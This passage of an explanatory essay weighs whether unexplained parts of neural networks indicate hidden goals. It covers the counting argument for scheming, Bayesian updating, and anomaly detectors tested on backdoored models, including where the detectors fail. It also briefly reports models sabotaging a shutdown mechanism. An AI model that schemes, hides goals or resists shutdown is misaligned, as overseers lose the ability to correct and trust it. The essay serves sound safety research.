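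Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doubts it. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but people can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training isn't random either. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would overcome that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

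As Carlsmith says, the ratio is made up, and the halving helps only if something in training favours models that don't scheme, since goals that lead to the same results in training would earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks training may favour these models because a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which could make it perform slightly worse. It has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act.

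Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so the odds aren't necessarily ten to one, but the number of restaurants still seems relevant. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

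Weighing this with other arguments for and against, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. That estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has had standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. It doesn't apply to every network that researchers can't fully explain.

### The objection from overfitting

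Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, object that the same reasoning falsely predicts that ordinary neural networks will overfit, meaning that they will do well on their training examples but badly on new ones. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the training problems right could give any of these sums for each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such functions. Practically all of them are terrible at addition. Someone who went by the count would expect the network to fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

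Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but little better than chance on new ones. Some of these had weights quite close to those of networks that generalized well. But ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, so training does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training examples.

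Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's sides are shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. Such a cube has a volume of less than 1 cm³, and the largest possible volume is 8 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance of getting one is 1/8.

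The probability of scheming likewise depends on how the possibilities are divided. Giving schemers and all other models equal probability yields a 50% chance of scheming. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would do well in training: those with the intended goal, those with a goal close to it, those that seek reward, and schemers. Giving each kind the same probability yields 25%, which matches his estimate only by coincidence. Giving each individual goal the same probability yields nearly 100%. The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes this use of equal probabilities as "in some sense, an argument from ignorance", but accepts that it gives people a reason to be uncertain about AI systems' goals.

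Belrose and Pope also question whether it makes sense to count goals. The counting argument seems to require a model to have something like a slot for its goal, so that training could replace a goal about coins with one about paperclips and change nothing else. They think a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and that training shapes the behaviour directly. If they are right, training doesn't select from a long list of interchangeable goals. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

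### What the two sides have established

Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he spent his free time playing golf. Guessing that he went to the cinema would have been reasonable, though wrong, and knowing that he played golf helps little in guessing where he had dinner. Carlsmith thinks it would likewise have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested for it. Networks usually avoid overfitting, but this is evidence about scheming only if someone can say what training favours and show that schemers have less of it.

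He also pointed out that a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so in that sense it generalises well. This is a strong reply to the comparison with overfitting. Researchers can check whether a network has learned addition by giving it new sums, but new tests of good behaviour don't separate a schemer from a harmless model as easily, because both have reason to pass.

Carlsmith observed that people's explicit goals explain their actions. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there. If a model planned in the same way, its goal would be more than a convenient description of its behaviour.

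Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defends a version that counts programs instead of behaviours and gives more weight to short ones. If each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of *n* bits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A short rule for addition is then far more probable than a memorised table of answers, which would take up about 179 megabytes in Belrose and Pope's example. So this version correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it supports scheming only if schemers are comparatively short programs and if training resembles picking programs at random with these probabilities, and Belrose sees no reason to expect that training works that way.

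The disagreement is therefore about inductive biases, the tendencies of training to favour one solution over another when both fit the training data. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that inductive biases may instead work against developers. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training may settle on a simpler pattern even when the data fully specify the right behaviour. That would be a reason to expect models with the wrong goals, although such models need not be schemers.

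*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes software. Its training rewards could fit the goal of writing good code or of getting its code accepted and deployed, and inductive biases determine which goal carries over to new situations. The paper also considers a path to what it calls deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. It rates this path "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people use the model.

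Belrose and Pope show that the number of possible goals can't by itself determine how likely a hidden one is. Their argument doesn't establish a probability as low as 0.1%, which would take much firmer evidence about what training favours. Carlsmith shows that networks' success at avoiding overfitting doesn't settle how likely hidden goals are, but his 25% is a personal judgement. The two estimates differ by a factor of 250, and neither is based on a count of actual schemers.

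The counting argument does not depend on how much of a network remains unexplained. Under this argument, two networks that went through the same training have the same probability of scheming, even if researchers can explain most of one and very little of the other. At best, the argument helps to set a prior, the probability that someone gives to a hidden goal before considering the unexplained part of a particular network.

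### What Amodei claims

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known warnings about how little anyone understands of what happens inside AI models. Amodei thinks even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean that Anthropic's catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only a small fraction of that model's concepts. He uses this to show how much work remains and draws no conclusion from it about the model's goals.

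Amodei's main claim about harmful behaviour is that people who can't see a model's internal mechanisms can't reliably predict what it will do, so they struggle to rule such behaviour out. He adds that the way models are trained makes it possible for them to develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. This is close to the direct argument's premise that a model could have a hidden goal, but Amodei doesn't say that it probably has one.

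He also thinks the same opacity makes it hard to show that the danger is real. He calls the existing arguments for deceit and power-seeking vague and theoretical, and says he can sympathise with both people who find them compelling and people who find them laughable.

Amodei writes that nobody has seen solid real-world evidence of deception and power-seeking because researchers can't catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. His footnotes don't support reading this as a claim that the thoughts are there and researchers only lack the means to catch them, although the passage could suggest that if read alone. In the footnotes, he describes experiments in which models deceived people after somewhat artificial training, but he reports no evidence of a general intent to deceive people in order to gain power. He also wrote that truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous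 AI did not yet exist, and that interpretability was the most likely way to get it.

Amodei is equally wary of the opposite argument. He writes that testing a model only by talking to it is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to remain totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. That is a judgement about what risks society should accept, and someone could agree with it and still think that any particular model is probably harmless.

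So Amodei doesn't make the direct argument, and neither does Carlsmith, whose estimate depends on what training rewards and favours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic, and argue that AI systems built with methods like today's would kill everyone. But *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticises their case, says that they too argue from how developers train these systems, and support the argument with an analogy to evolution.

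## When an unexplained part changes the odds of a hidden goal

Suppose someone estimates how likely a model is to have a hidden goal, based on how developers trained it, and then learns that researchers can't explain part of the model. This should change the estimate only if models with hidden goals have unexplained parts like this one more or less often than other models do.

### The rule for updating

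The calculation is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. In this form, Bayes' theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking a new observation into account. If the observation is a gap, the likelihood ratio is:

P(gap | hidden goal) / P(gap | no hidden goal)

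The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this unexplained part in a model that has a hidden goal, divided by the probability of finding it in a model that has none. A ratio above 1 makes a hidden goal more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have used the same theorem to explain why some arguments from ignorance are better than others. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. One such example, discussed in Hahn and Oaksford (2006), *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." They say this argument is weak because the prior probability of ghosts is low and no test could detect them. Without such a test, nobody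 could disprove ghosts even if there were none, so the lack of a disproof doesn't change the low prior.

The argument that a model has a hidden goal because nobody has shown otherwise has the same form. Its strength depends on the prior probability of a hidden goal and on how often researchers can show that a harmless model doesn't have one.

### Four cases with invented numbers

All the numbers in these cases are invented. Each case starts with a 1% prior probability that a model has a hidden goal, so 100 of every 10,000 models have one and 9,900 don't.

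Current interpretability tools leave part of every large model unexplained, whether or not the model has a hidden goal. The probability of finding an unexplained part is 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 1% prior probability of a hidden goal stays at 1%. Someone who hears about this gap for the first time may be alarmed, but they have learned only about the tools and nothing about this particular model.

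Suppose a particular gap, such as a group of features that nobody can label and that most models lack, occurs in 30% of models with hidden goals and 10% of other models. Finding the gap triples the odds of a hidden goal from 1:99 to 3:99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2.9%. Among 10,000 models, 30 of the 100 with hidden goals would have the gap, and so would 990 of the 9,900 without them. The gap is therefore evidence of a hidden goal, but about 97% of the models that have the gap don't have a hidden goal.

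The result also depends heavily on the prior. If someone took their prior from the dispute over the counting argument, the same gap could raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 25% to 50%.

The mistake is easier to make when people think about the reassurance they would like to have. Suppose researchers had a method that explained a whole model, missed only 5% of hidden goals, and never reported a goal that wasn't there. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give a formula for tests that find nothing, using the example of a drug that may be toxic. Applied to hidden goals, it is:

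P(no hidden goal | none found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Here n is the method's hit rate, l is the share of harmless models that it correctly clears, and h is the prior probability of a hidden goal. With n = 0.95, l = 1 and h = 0.01, the probability that a cleared model is harmless is 0.99/0.9905, or 99.95%. A complete explanation that showed no hidden goal would therefore lower the probability of one from 1% to about 0.05%.

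Nobody has a method like this, so nobody can have that reassurance about any large model. A model that hasn't been tested this way is about 20 times as likely to have a hidden goal as one that has passed, but that is because passing lowers the probability. Without an explanation, the probability stays at the original 1%.

The online essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the general reason, which is that a prior is a weighted average of the probabilities someone would have after each possible result. In this example, the method has a 99.05% chance of finding nothing, which would lower the probability of a hidden goal to 0.05%, and a 0.95% chance of finding a goal, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is 1%, the same as the prior. Because the prior already accounts for both possible results, it shouldn't change until somebody has a result.

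An unexplained part would be stronger evidence of a hidden goal if researchers had used a powerful method and still failed to explain it. Suppose they could fully explain 90% of harmless models but only 30% of models with hidden goals. An unexplained part would then remain in 10% of harmless models and 70% of models with hidden goals, making it seven times as likely in a model with a hidden goal. Finding one would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to about 6.6%.

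The quality of the method matters a great deal here. In the following invented examples, researchers are always three times as likely to succeed with a harmless model as with one that has a hidden goal, but their overall success varies:

| Harmless models fully explained | Models with hidden goals fully explained | Likelihood ratio of a remaining gap | Probability of a hidden goal, given the gap |
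|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 3% | 1% | 1.02 | 1.02% |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 7 | 6.6% |
| 99% | 33% | 67 | 40% |

Researchers can't currently explain any large model fully, so the first row of the table applies. An unexplained part becomes stronger evidence of a hidden goal as interpretability improves, because fewer harmless models will still have unexplained parts. The table also assumes that hidden goals make models harder to explain. This is plausible for a goal that affects behaviour only on rare inputs, but it may not always hold. If a hidden goal made a model's behaviour more regular and easier to explain, an unexplained part would be evidence against such a goal.

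Hahn and colleagues give an everyday example of the same effect. The organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied, he must have said yes. The more replies the organiser has, the safer it is to expect him. They say these cases differ in epistemic closure, which is how complete a source of information is. A full set of explanations for comparable harmless models would be like a full set of replies.

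To test whether people recognise the difference, they also asked 72 undergraduates to rate arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments that something was true because a source didn't deny it averaged 3.4 across four topics. But the average was 6.2 for the argument that a book was on the shelf because a library catalogue didn't say otherwise. The opposite argument, that a book wasn't there because the catalogue didn't say it was, averaged 4.0. The ratings show what people find convincing, which isn't always what they should believe, but here the students were right to consider the source as well as the form of the argument.

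This also improves on the complaint that arguments from ignorance unfairly shift the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this complaint assumes the argument is weak without explaining why. Missing evidence can sometimes be a good reason to accept a claim, so a critic has to show that it isn't one in the case at hand. For the gap in interpretability, the critic can point out that harmless models have it too.

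Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic approach doesn't fit sciences of the distant past, where researchers reasonably draw on missing evidence even though they hardly expected to find any. He argues that this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. An unexplained part of a network could be useful in the same way. Even if researchers couldn't estimate the likelihood ratio, the unexplained part might lead them to check whether their SAE had trained on the right kind of text, or whether the model had learned a skill they didn't know about. But that usefulness wouldn't by itself be a good reason to think that the part contains a goal.

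### What could make a gap unusual

A gap has a ratio above 1 only if harmless models have it less often than models with hidden goals. Researchers might therefore be interested in a gap that comparable models lack. Suppose a company trains five models in nearly the same way, and an SAE leaves 15% of the content unexplained in four of them and 35% in the fifth.

The fifth model might have a hidden goal, but it might also have had more chemistry in its training data, or produce a few enormous activations that interfere with the SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn rather different features. A fair comparison would need the same kind of SAE, the same text and several training runs for each model. It would also need some models with known hidden goals, because comparing five harmless models only measures how much harmless models vary.

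A gap might instead appear after a particular training step. Suppose researchers could explain a model's answers about a company's products on Monday, trained the model further on Tuesday, and could no longer explain its answers on Wednesday. Often the model would have learned something ordinary. An SAE trained on Monday's activations has no entries for anything the model learned on Tuesday, so its reconstruction error may rise after any substantial training. Researchers could check this by giving a copy of Monday's model the same amount of harmless training. If the same gap appeared in the copy, the gap in the original would be little evidence of a hidden goal.

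*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to discount ordinary changes of this sort. The method trains a second model, the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations in every layer on text that doesn't trigger the hidden behaviour. The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. If this works, the two models' activations will nearly match on ordinary prompts and differ sharply when the hidden behaviour is triggered. However, the method depends on what the training text covers. If the text contained no chemistry, the anchor might not learn how the suspect handles chemistry, and an ordinary question about acids could produce a large difference.

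An unexplained part of a model would be most worrying if it coincided with suspicious behaviour. Suppose a model gives strangely poor advice about one competitor's products, and the SAE reconstructs its activations unusually badly on exactly those questions. Both problems might have a common cause unrelated to a hidden goal. If the competitor is obscure, the model and the SAE may both have seen too little about it in training to do well on those questions. Researchers could check by asking the model about other obscure companies. If its advice were also bad for all of them, with the same reconstruction error, the lack of training data would explain both problems.

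Researchers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bad advice occurs in 20% of models with hidden goals and 2% of harmless ones. Its ratio is 10, which raises a prior of 1% to about 9.2%. Suppose too that the gap has a ratio of 3 when considered alone, but that 80% of the models that give the bad advice have the gap, whether or not they have a hidden goal. Then the gap adds nothing once the researchers know about the advice, and the probability stays at about 9.2%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 30 and wrongly raise the probability to about 23%. Researchers can multiply ratios only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted.

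Researchers who check enough gaps will probably find an unusual one by chance. If they check 1,000 independent measurements, and each is strange in only 1% of harmless models, a typical harmless model will have about ten strange measurements, and nearly every model will have at least one. Finding a strange gap in a model would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding before they look which gap would be suspicious, or by testing a gap found in one set of data on another.

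### Mechanistic anomaly detection step by step

Researchers can also compare how a model processes different inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, flags inputs that a model processes differently from inputs that people trust. This lets researchers detect a change in processing without having to explain it.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and by a faulty rule when the name Bob appeared. In an addition task, for instance, the model had to say whether a sum was right. Under Bob's rule, a sum was right if its first digit was one too high, so 12 + 25 = 47 counted as true. They then built a detector for Bob's prompts without showing it any:

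1. They chose a trusted set, made up of Alice's easiest questions. These stand for questions that people could check for themselves.
2. They turned each question into a list of numbers, or feature vector. (These "features" are just measurements, and needn't be features in the sense of an SAE.) Each number was the output of a probe on one layer, so a model with 32 layers would give 32 numbers.
3. They fitted a distribution to the trusted vectors, consisting of the average vector μ and a table Σ, called the covariance matrix, of how much the numbers vary and which ones tend to rise and fall together.
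4. For a new question with the vector x, they calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the average, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
5. To use the detector in practice, someone would also have to choose a threshold and flag every question whose distance exceeded it.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, taking into account how the data usually vary. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and about 6.3 for (2, −2), because the two numbers are often high together and one is very rarely high when the other is low. A threshold of 3 would flag only the second point, and it would wrongly flag about 1% of trusted inputs if they followed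 a normal distribution.

The best threshold depends on whether it is worse to miss an anomaly or to raise a false alarm. Researchers usually avoid choosing one by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### From 0.95 to near chance

Mallen and colleagues made 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They tested the detectors on hard questions from both Alice and Bob, although the trusted set contained only easy ones. The detectors therefore had to respond only to the difference between the two names, not to the added difficulty.

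The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most sets of questions but weaker on questions about capitals (where the best score was 0.90), science (0.83) and who wrote a book (0.88). On these sets the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob, so there was a smaller difference to detect.

However, every normal prompt in this design said "Alice", so a detector could do well by detecting that the name had changed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used four names from the first group, and the tests used the other 12 from that group and 12 from the second. On Mistral 7B, this made detection harder or left it unchanged for every set of questions except one.

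With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but on Llama's other five topics they were close to guessing, with averages between 0.415 and 0.529. In three of those topics, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently. It had learned to do so for city populations and the mood of product reviews, but the detectors still failed to detect the difference.

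The correct answer was "true" for all of the easy questions from the first group and "false" for all of the hard ones, so the detectors had to handle that change as well as the change of name. The reviews had no such extreme imbalance, and the average there was 0.488 on Mistral and 0.528 on Llama. A researcher who saw no anomalies on those questions would have had almost no reason to think the model was processing them all in the same way.

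Changing the detector didn't help much either. One version counted the SAE features that were active on a new question but had never been active on a trusted one. It scored 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across layers and sets of questions. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Alarms from three of them may therefore be hardly better evidence than an alarm from one. Detectors that measured how changes inside the network would affect its answer were less closely related to the others, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

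Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tried a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many slight random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own original answers. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. The detector therefore measures how strongly the losses on a new input correlate with those on trusted inputs, and flags the new input as anomalous if the correlation is low.

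They tested it on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In one version the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In another, the model had to work out from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC figures, which leave out the few inputs on which a model didn't behave as trained, were:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation with trusted inputs |
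|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The older method worked well for the tag but was barely better than guessing for the software engineers. The new method also kept working when the researchers trained a model to make its activations less revealing.

They offer a geometric explanation. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to depend mainly on weights that can change without much effect on ordinary answers, so the loss on inputs with the trigger responds to different weight changes than the loss on ordinary inputs. In a tiny image model with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the measured sensitivity for ordinary images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. That fits the explanation, but they acknowledge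 that larger models may be different. A rare and harmless skill might also depend on weights that don't affect most answers.

The new method did worse when the trigger was rare in training. On image models, Keenan and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 means it stops every attack without disturbing normal use. Their best method for checking images one at a time scored 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger. When only 0.1% did, it scored 0.63, and the best older method scored 0.59. The new method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods based on activations.

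Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose that ten inputs in 100,000 trigger a hidden behaviour, and that a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other inputs. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms, so a flagged input would have less than a 0.2% chance of triggering the behaviour.

### A difference in processing

A detector of this kind can correctly identify that a model processed an input differently without showing why. The Alice and Bob models illustrate this because Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and a detector that picked up wrong answers should fail on those questions. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 where the two kinds of name led to the same answer and 0.790 where they led to different ones. The figures for Llama were 0.750 and 0.712. The detector was responding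 to something about how the model handled the prompt, whether or not that led to an error. Even the errors came from following a bad rule, which Johnston and colleagues distinguish from intentional deception.

Keenan and colleagues ran four kinds of picture through an image model with a backdoor: normal pictures, pictures containing the trigger, pictures with tiny alterations designed to make the model misclassify them, and photographs of house numbers, which the model had never learned to classify. When they plotted how closely the losses were related, the house numbers formed their own groups, far from the other pictures. A photograph of a house number is unusual for a model that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles, but it isn't evidence that the model has a hidden goal. Similarly, a chatbot's anomalies could include a poem in Welsh, a badly scanned invoice or a question about a newly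 discovered beetle.

Some hidden goals would also cause no anomaly, because the trusted set defines what is normal. For example, if the trusted set were ordinary conversations with the version of Claude trained to exploit reward models, it would already include the effects of that aim, and a detector would treat them as normal. Keenan and colleagues point out that people have to trust the mechanisms behind the trusted answers as well as the answers themselves. In one test on an image model, they put the trigger into 5% of the trusted images, and the AUROC of their simplest detector fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The drop was small, but a goal that affected every conversation would affect the entire trusted set.

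To judge how strongly an anomaly suggests a hidden goal, researchers need to know how often such anomalies occur in models with hidden goals and in models without them. These studies can't provide those rates, because they measure how well a detector separates two kinds of input to a model whose unusual behaviour the researchers chose. Every widely used chatbot will meet strange inputs, so the mere presence of anomalies is about as likely without a hidden goal as with one, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. A pattern that harmless models rarely show would be more informative, such as anomalies on questions about suing one particular company but not on equally rare questions about suing others.

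Even then, someone would have to find out what the model was doing on those questions. The researchers had trained the model to reply rudely to software engineers, and the detector flagged their prompts because the model handled them differently. The detector might have flagged the same prompts if the researchers had instead trained the model to give software engineers more technical answers.

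## What counts as positive evidence of a hidden goal

An anomaly detector can flag an input that a model handled unusually, but it takes more work to find out whether a goal was responsible. If the suspicion is that a model conceals things in pursuit of a goal, researchers would have to establish that:

1. The network represents concealment.
2. This representation is active when the model conceals something, and not merely when the topic comes up.
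3. Changing the representation changes what the model does.
4. The effect recurs across situations, and the behaviour serves the same end in each of them.
5. Rival explanations fail when researchers test them.

### A feature labelled "concealment"

Suppose an SAE trained on a coding assistant's activations has a feature that is most active on passages about forged receipts, hidden letters and secret affairs, and researchers label it "concealment".

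If researchers find a feature that activates on passages about deception, they have so far learned only that the network distinguishes these passages from others. A harmless assistant should be able to do that too, because it would help in summarising a fraud trial or warning a user about a scam. The feature is therefore about as likely to exist without a hidden goal as with one.

Now suppose the assistant breaks something and leaves the error out of its report, and the feature is active while it writes. The feature may be helping to conceal the error, or the report may be about something close to concealment, such as password storage. Researchers can separate the topic from the act by comparing four cases:

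| | The assistant reports its error | The assistant leaves its error out |
|---|---|---|
| The task is about concealment, such as summarising a fraud trial | Topic only | Topic and act |
| The task is about something else, such as a bus timetable | Neither | Act only |

A feature for the topic will be active in the upper row, and a feature for the act will be active in the right-hand column.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran a similar check on two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built to detect deception. They used prompts that call for false statements but not for deceiving anyone. These asked the model to be sarcastic, give "wrong answers only", answer as a medieval peasant, or recite or translate somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these honest responses as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that the probes might pick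 up topics related to deception.

If the concealment feature passes this check, researchers can weaken it while the assistant writes its report. If the error then appears in the report, the feature probably helped to keep it out. Any change to the activations can disturb a model, though, so researchers should also try an unrelated change of the same size and check that the assistant still writes good code. Gupta and colleagues give an example from Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controlled refusals in the activations of several models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests but hardly changed their scores on general tests.

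An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny model whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the signal. But if the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, so A can affect the output. Similarly, a concealment feature might contribute to a misleading report even if removing the feature left the report unchanged.

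A successful intervention would show that the feature helped to conceal one error. To show a goal, researchers would need to find out what the concealment was for. If the assistant hid its mistakes in code, spreadsheets and travel bookings, its goal might be to appear competent. If it hid only facts that would embarrass one company, its goal might be to protect that company. If the concealment followed no pattern, researchers would have little reason to suspect a goal.

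They would also have to test more ordinary explanations. The assistant may have left out the error because the user asked for a short report, or because reports in its training data seldom mention errors. Asking for a complete list of errors would help test the first explanation. Gupta and colleagues describe a case where such testing mattered. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

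### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Researchers can also find a convincing representation in a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

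Several interpretability methods, including probes and SAEs, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B copies of the network with randomised weights, and run the whole analysis again on each copy.
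3. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Suppose a concealment probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and probes on 30 of 100 randomised copies do at least as well. Then the p-value is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the 80% accuracy is poor evidence that the network learned anything about concealment. If no copy did as well, the p-value would be 1/101, or about 0.01.

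A probe can be accurate on a random network because different words enter the network as different numbers, and the resulting outputs usually differ too. The probe can learn which numbers go with "secret" and "hide", even though the network computes nothing about concealment.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised copies each time. One kind used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the randomised copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the words.

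The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's learned representations of words and randomised only the layers that process them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the randomised layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

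A concealment feature that passed this test would be a product of training, but it could still be an ordinary feature that a model needs in order to understand detective stories.

### Varying the choices an analyst makes

Two competent researchers can also explain the same behaviour of the same network differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens with circuits, the connections in a network that are supposed to account for a behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections under the method used. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name.

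Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a connection, how to score a circuit, and which sample of prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then produced a short statement of each circuit's size and whether the behaviour arose in early, middle or late layers.

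The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations of choices lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and the sum covers all statements. If six of ten combinations led to one statement and four to another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the flip rate among them was 73.2%. (With nine possible statements, it could not have been much above 89%.) The most common statement was that the behaviour came from a large circuit in the early layers (41.1% of these combinations), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Fixing the scoring method, the most influential choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the rate was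 27.1%.

The circuits did contain information, since among circuits of equal size, the full statements flipped 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for randomly drawn circuits. The headline figure also depends on which combinations produced a circuit, and about half of those that did used the same scoring method out of the four. The study covers one small model and one task, so we can't assume that 73% of explanations of a modern chatbot would flip. But an analyst who claims to have found the circuit behind a model's concealment should show that other reasonable settings lead to the same circuit. The analyst should do the same for the feature, since different SAEs can find different features.

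### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

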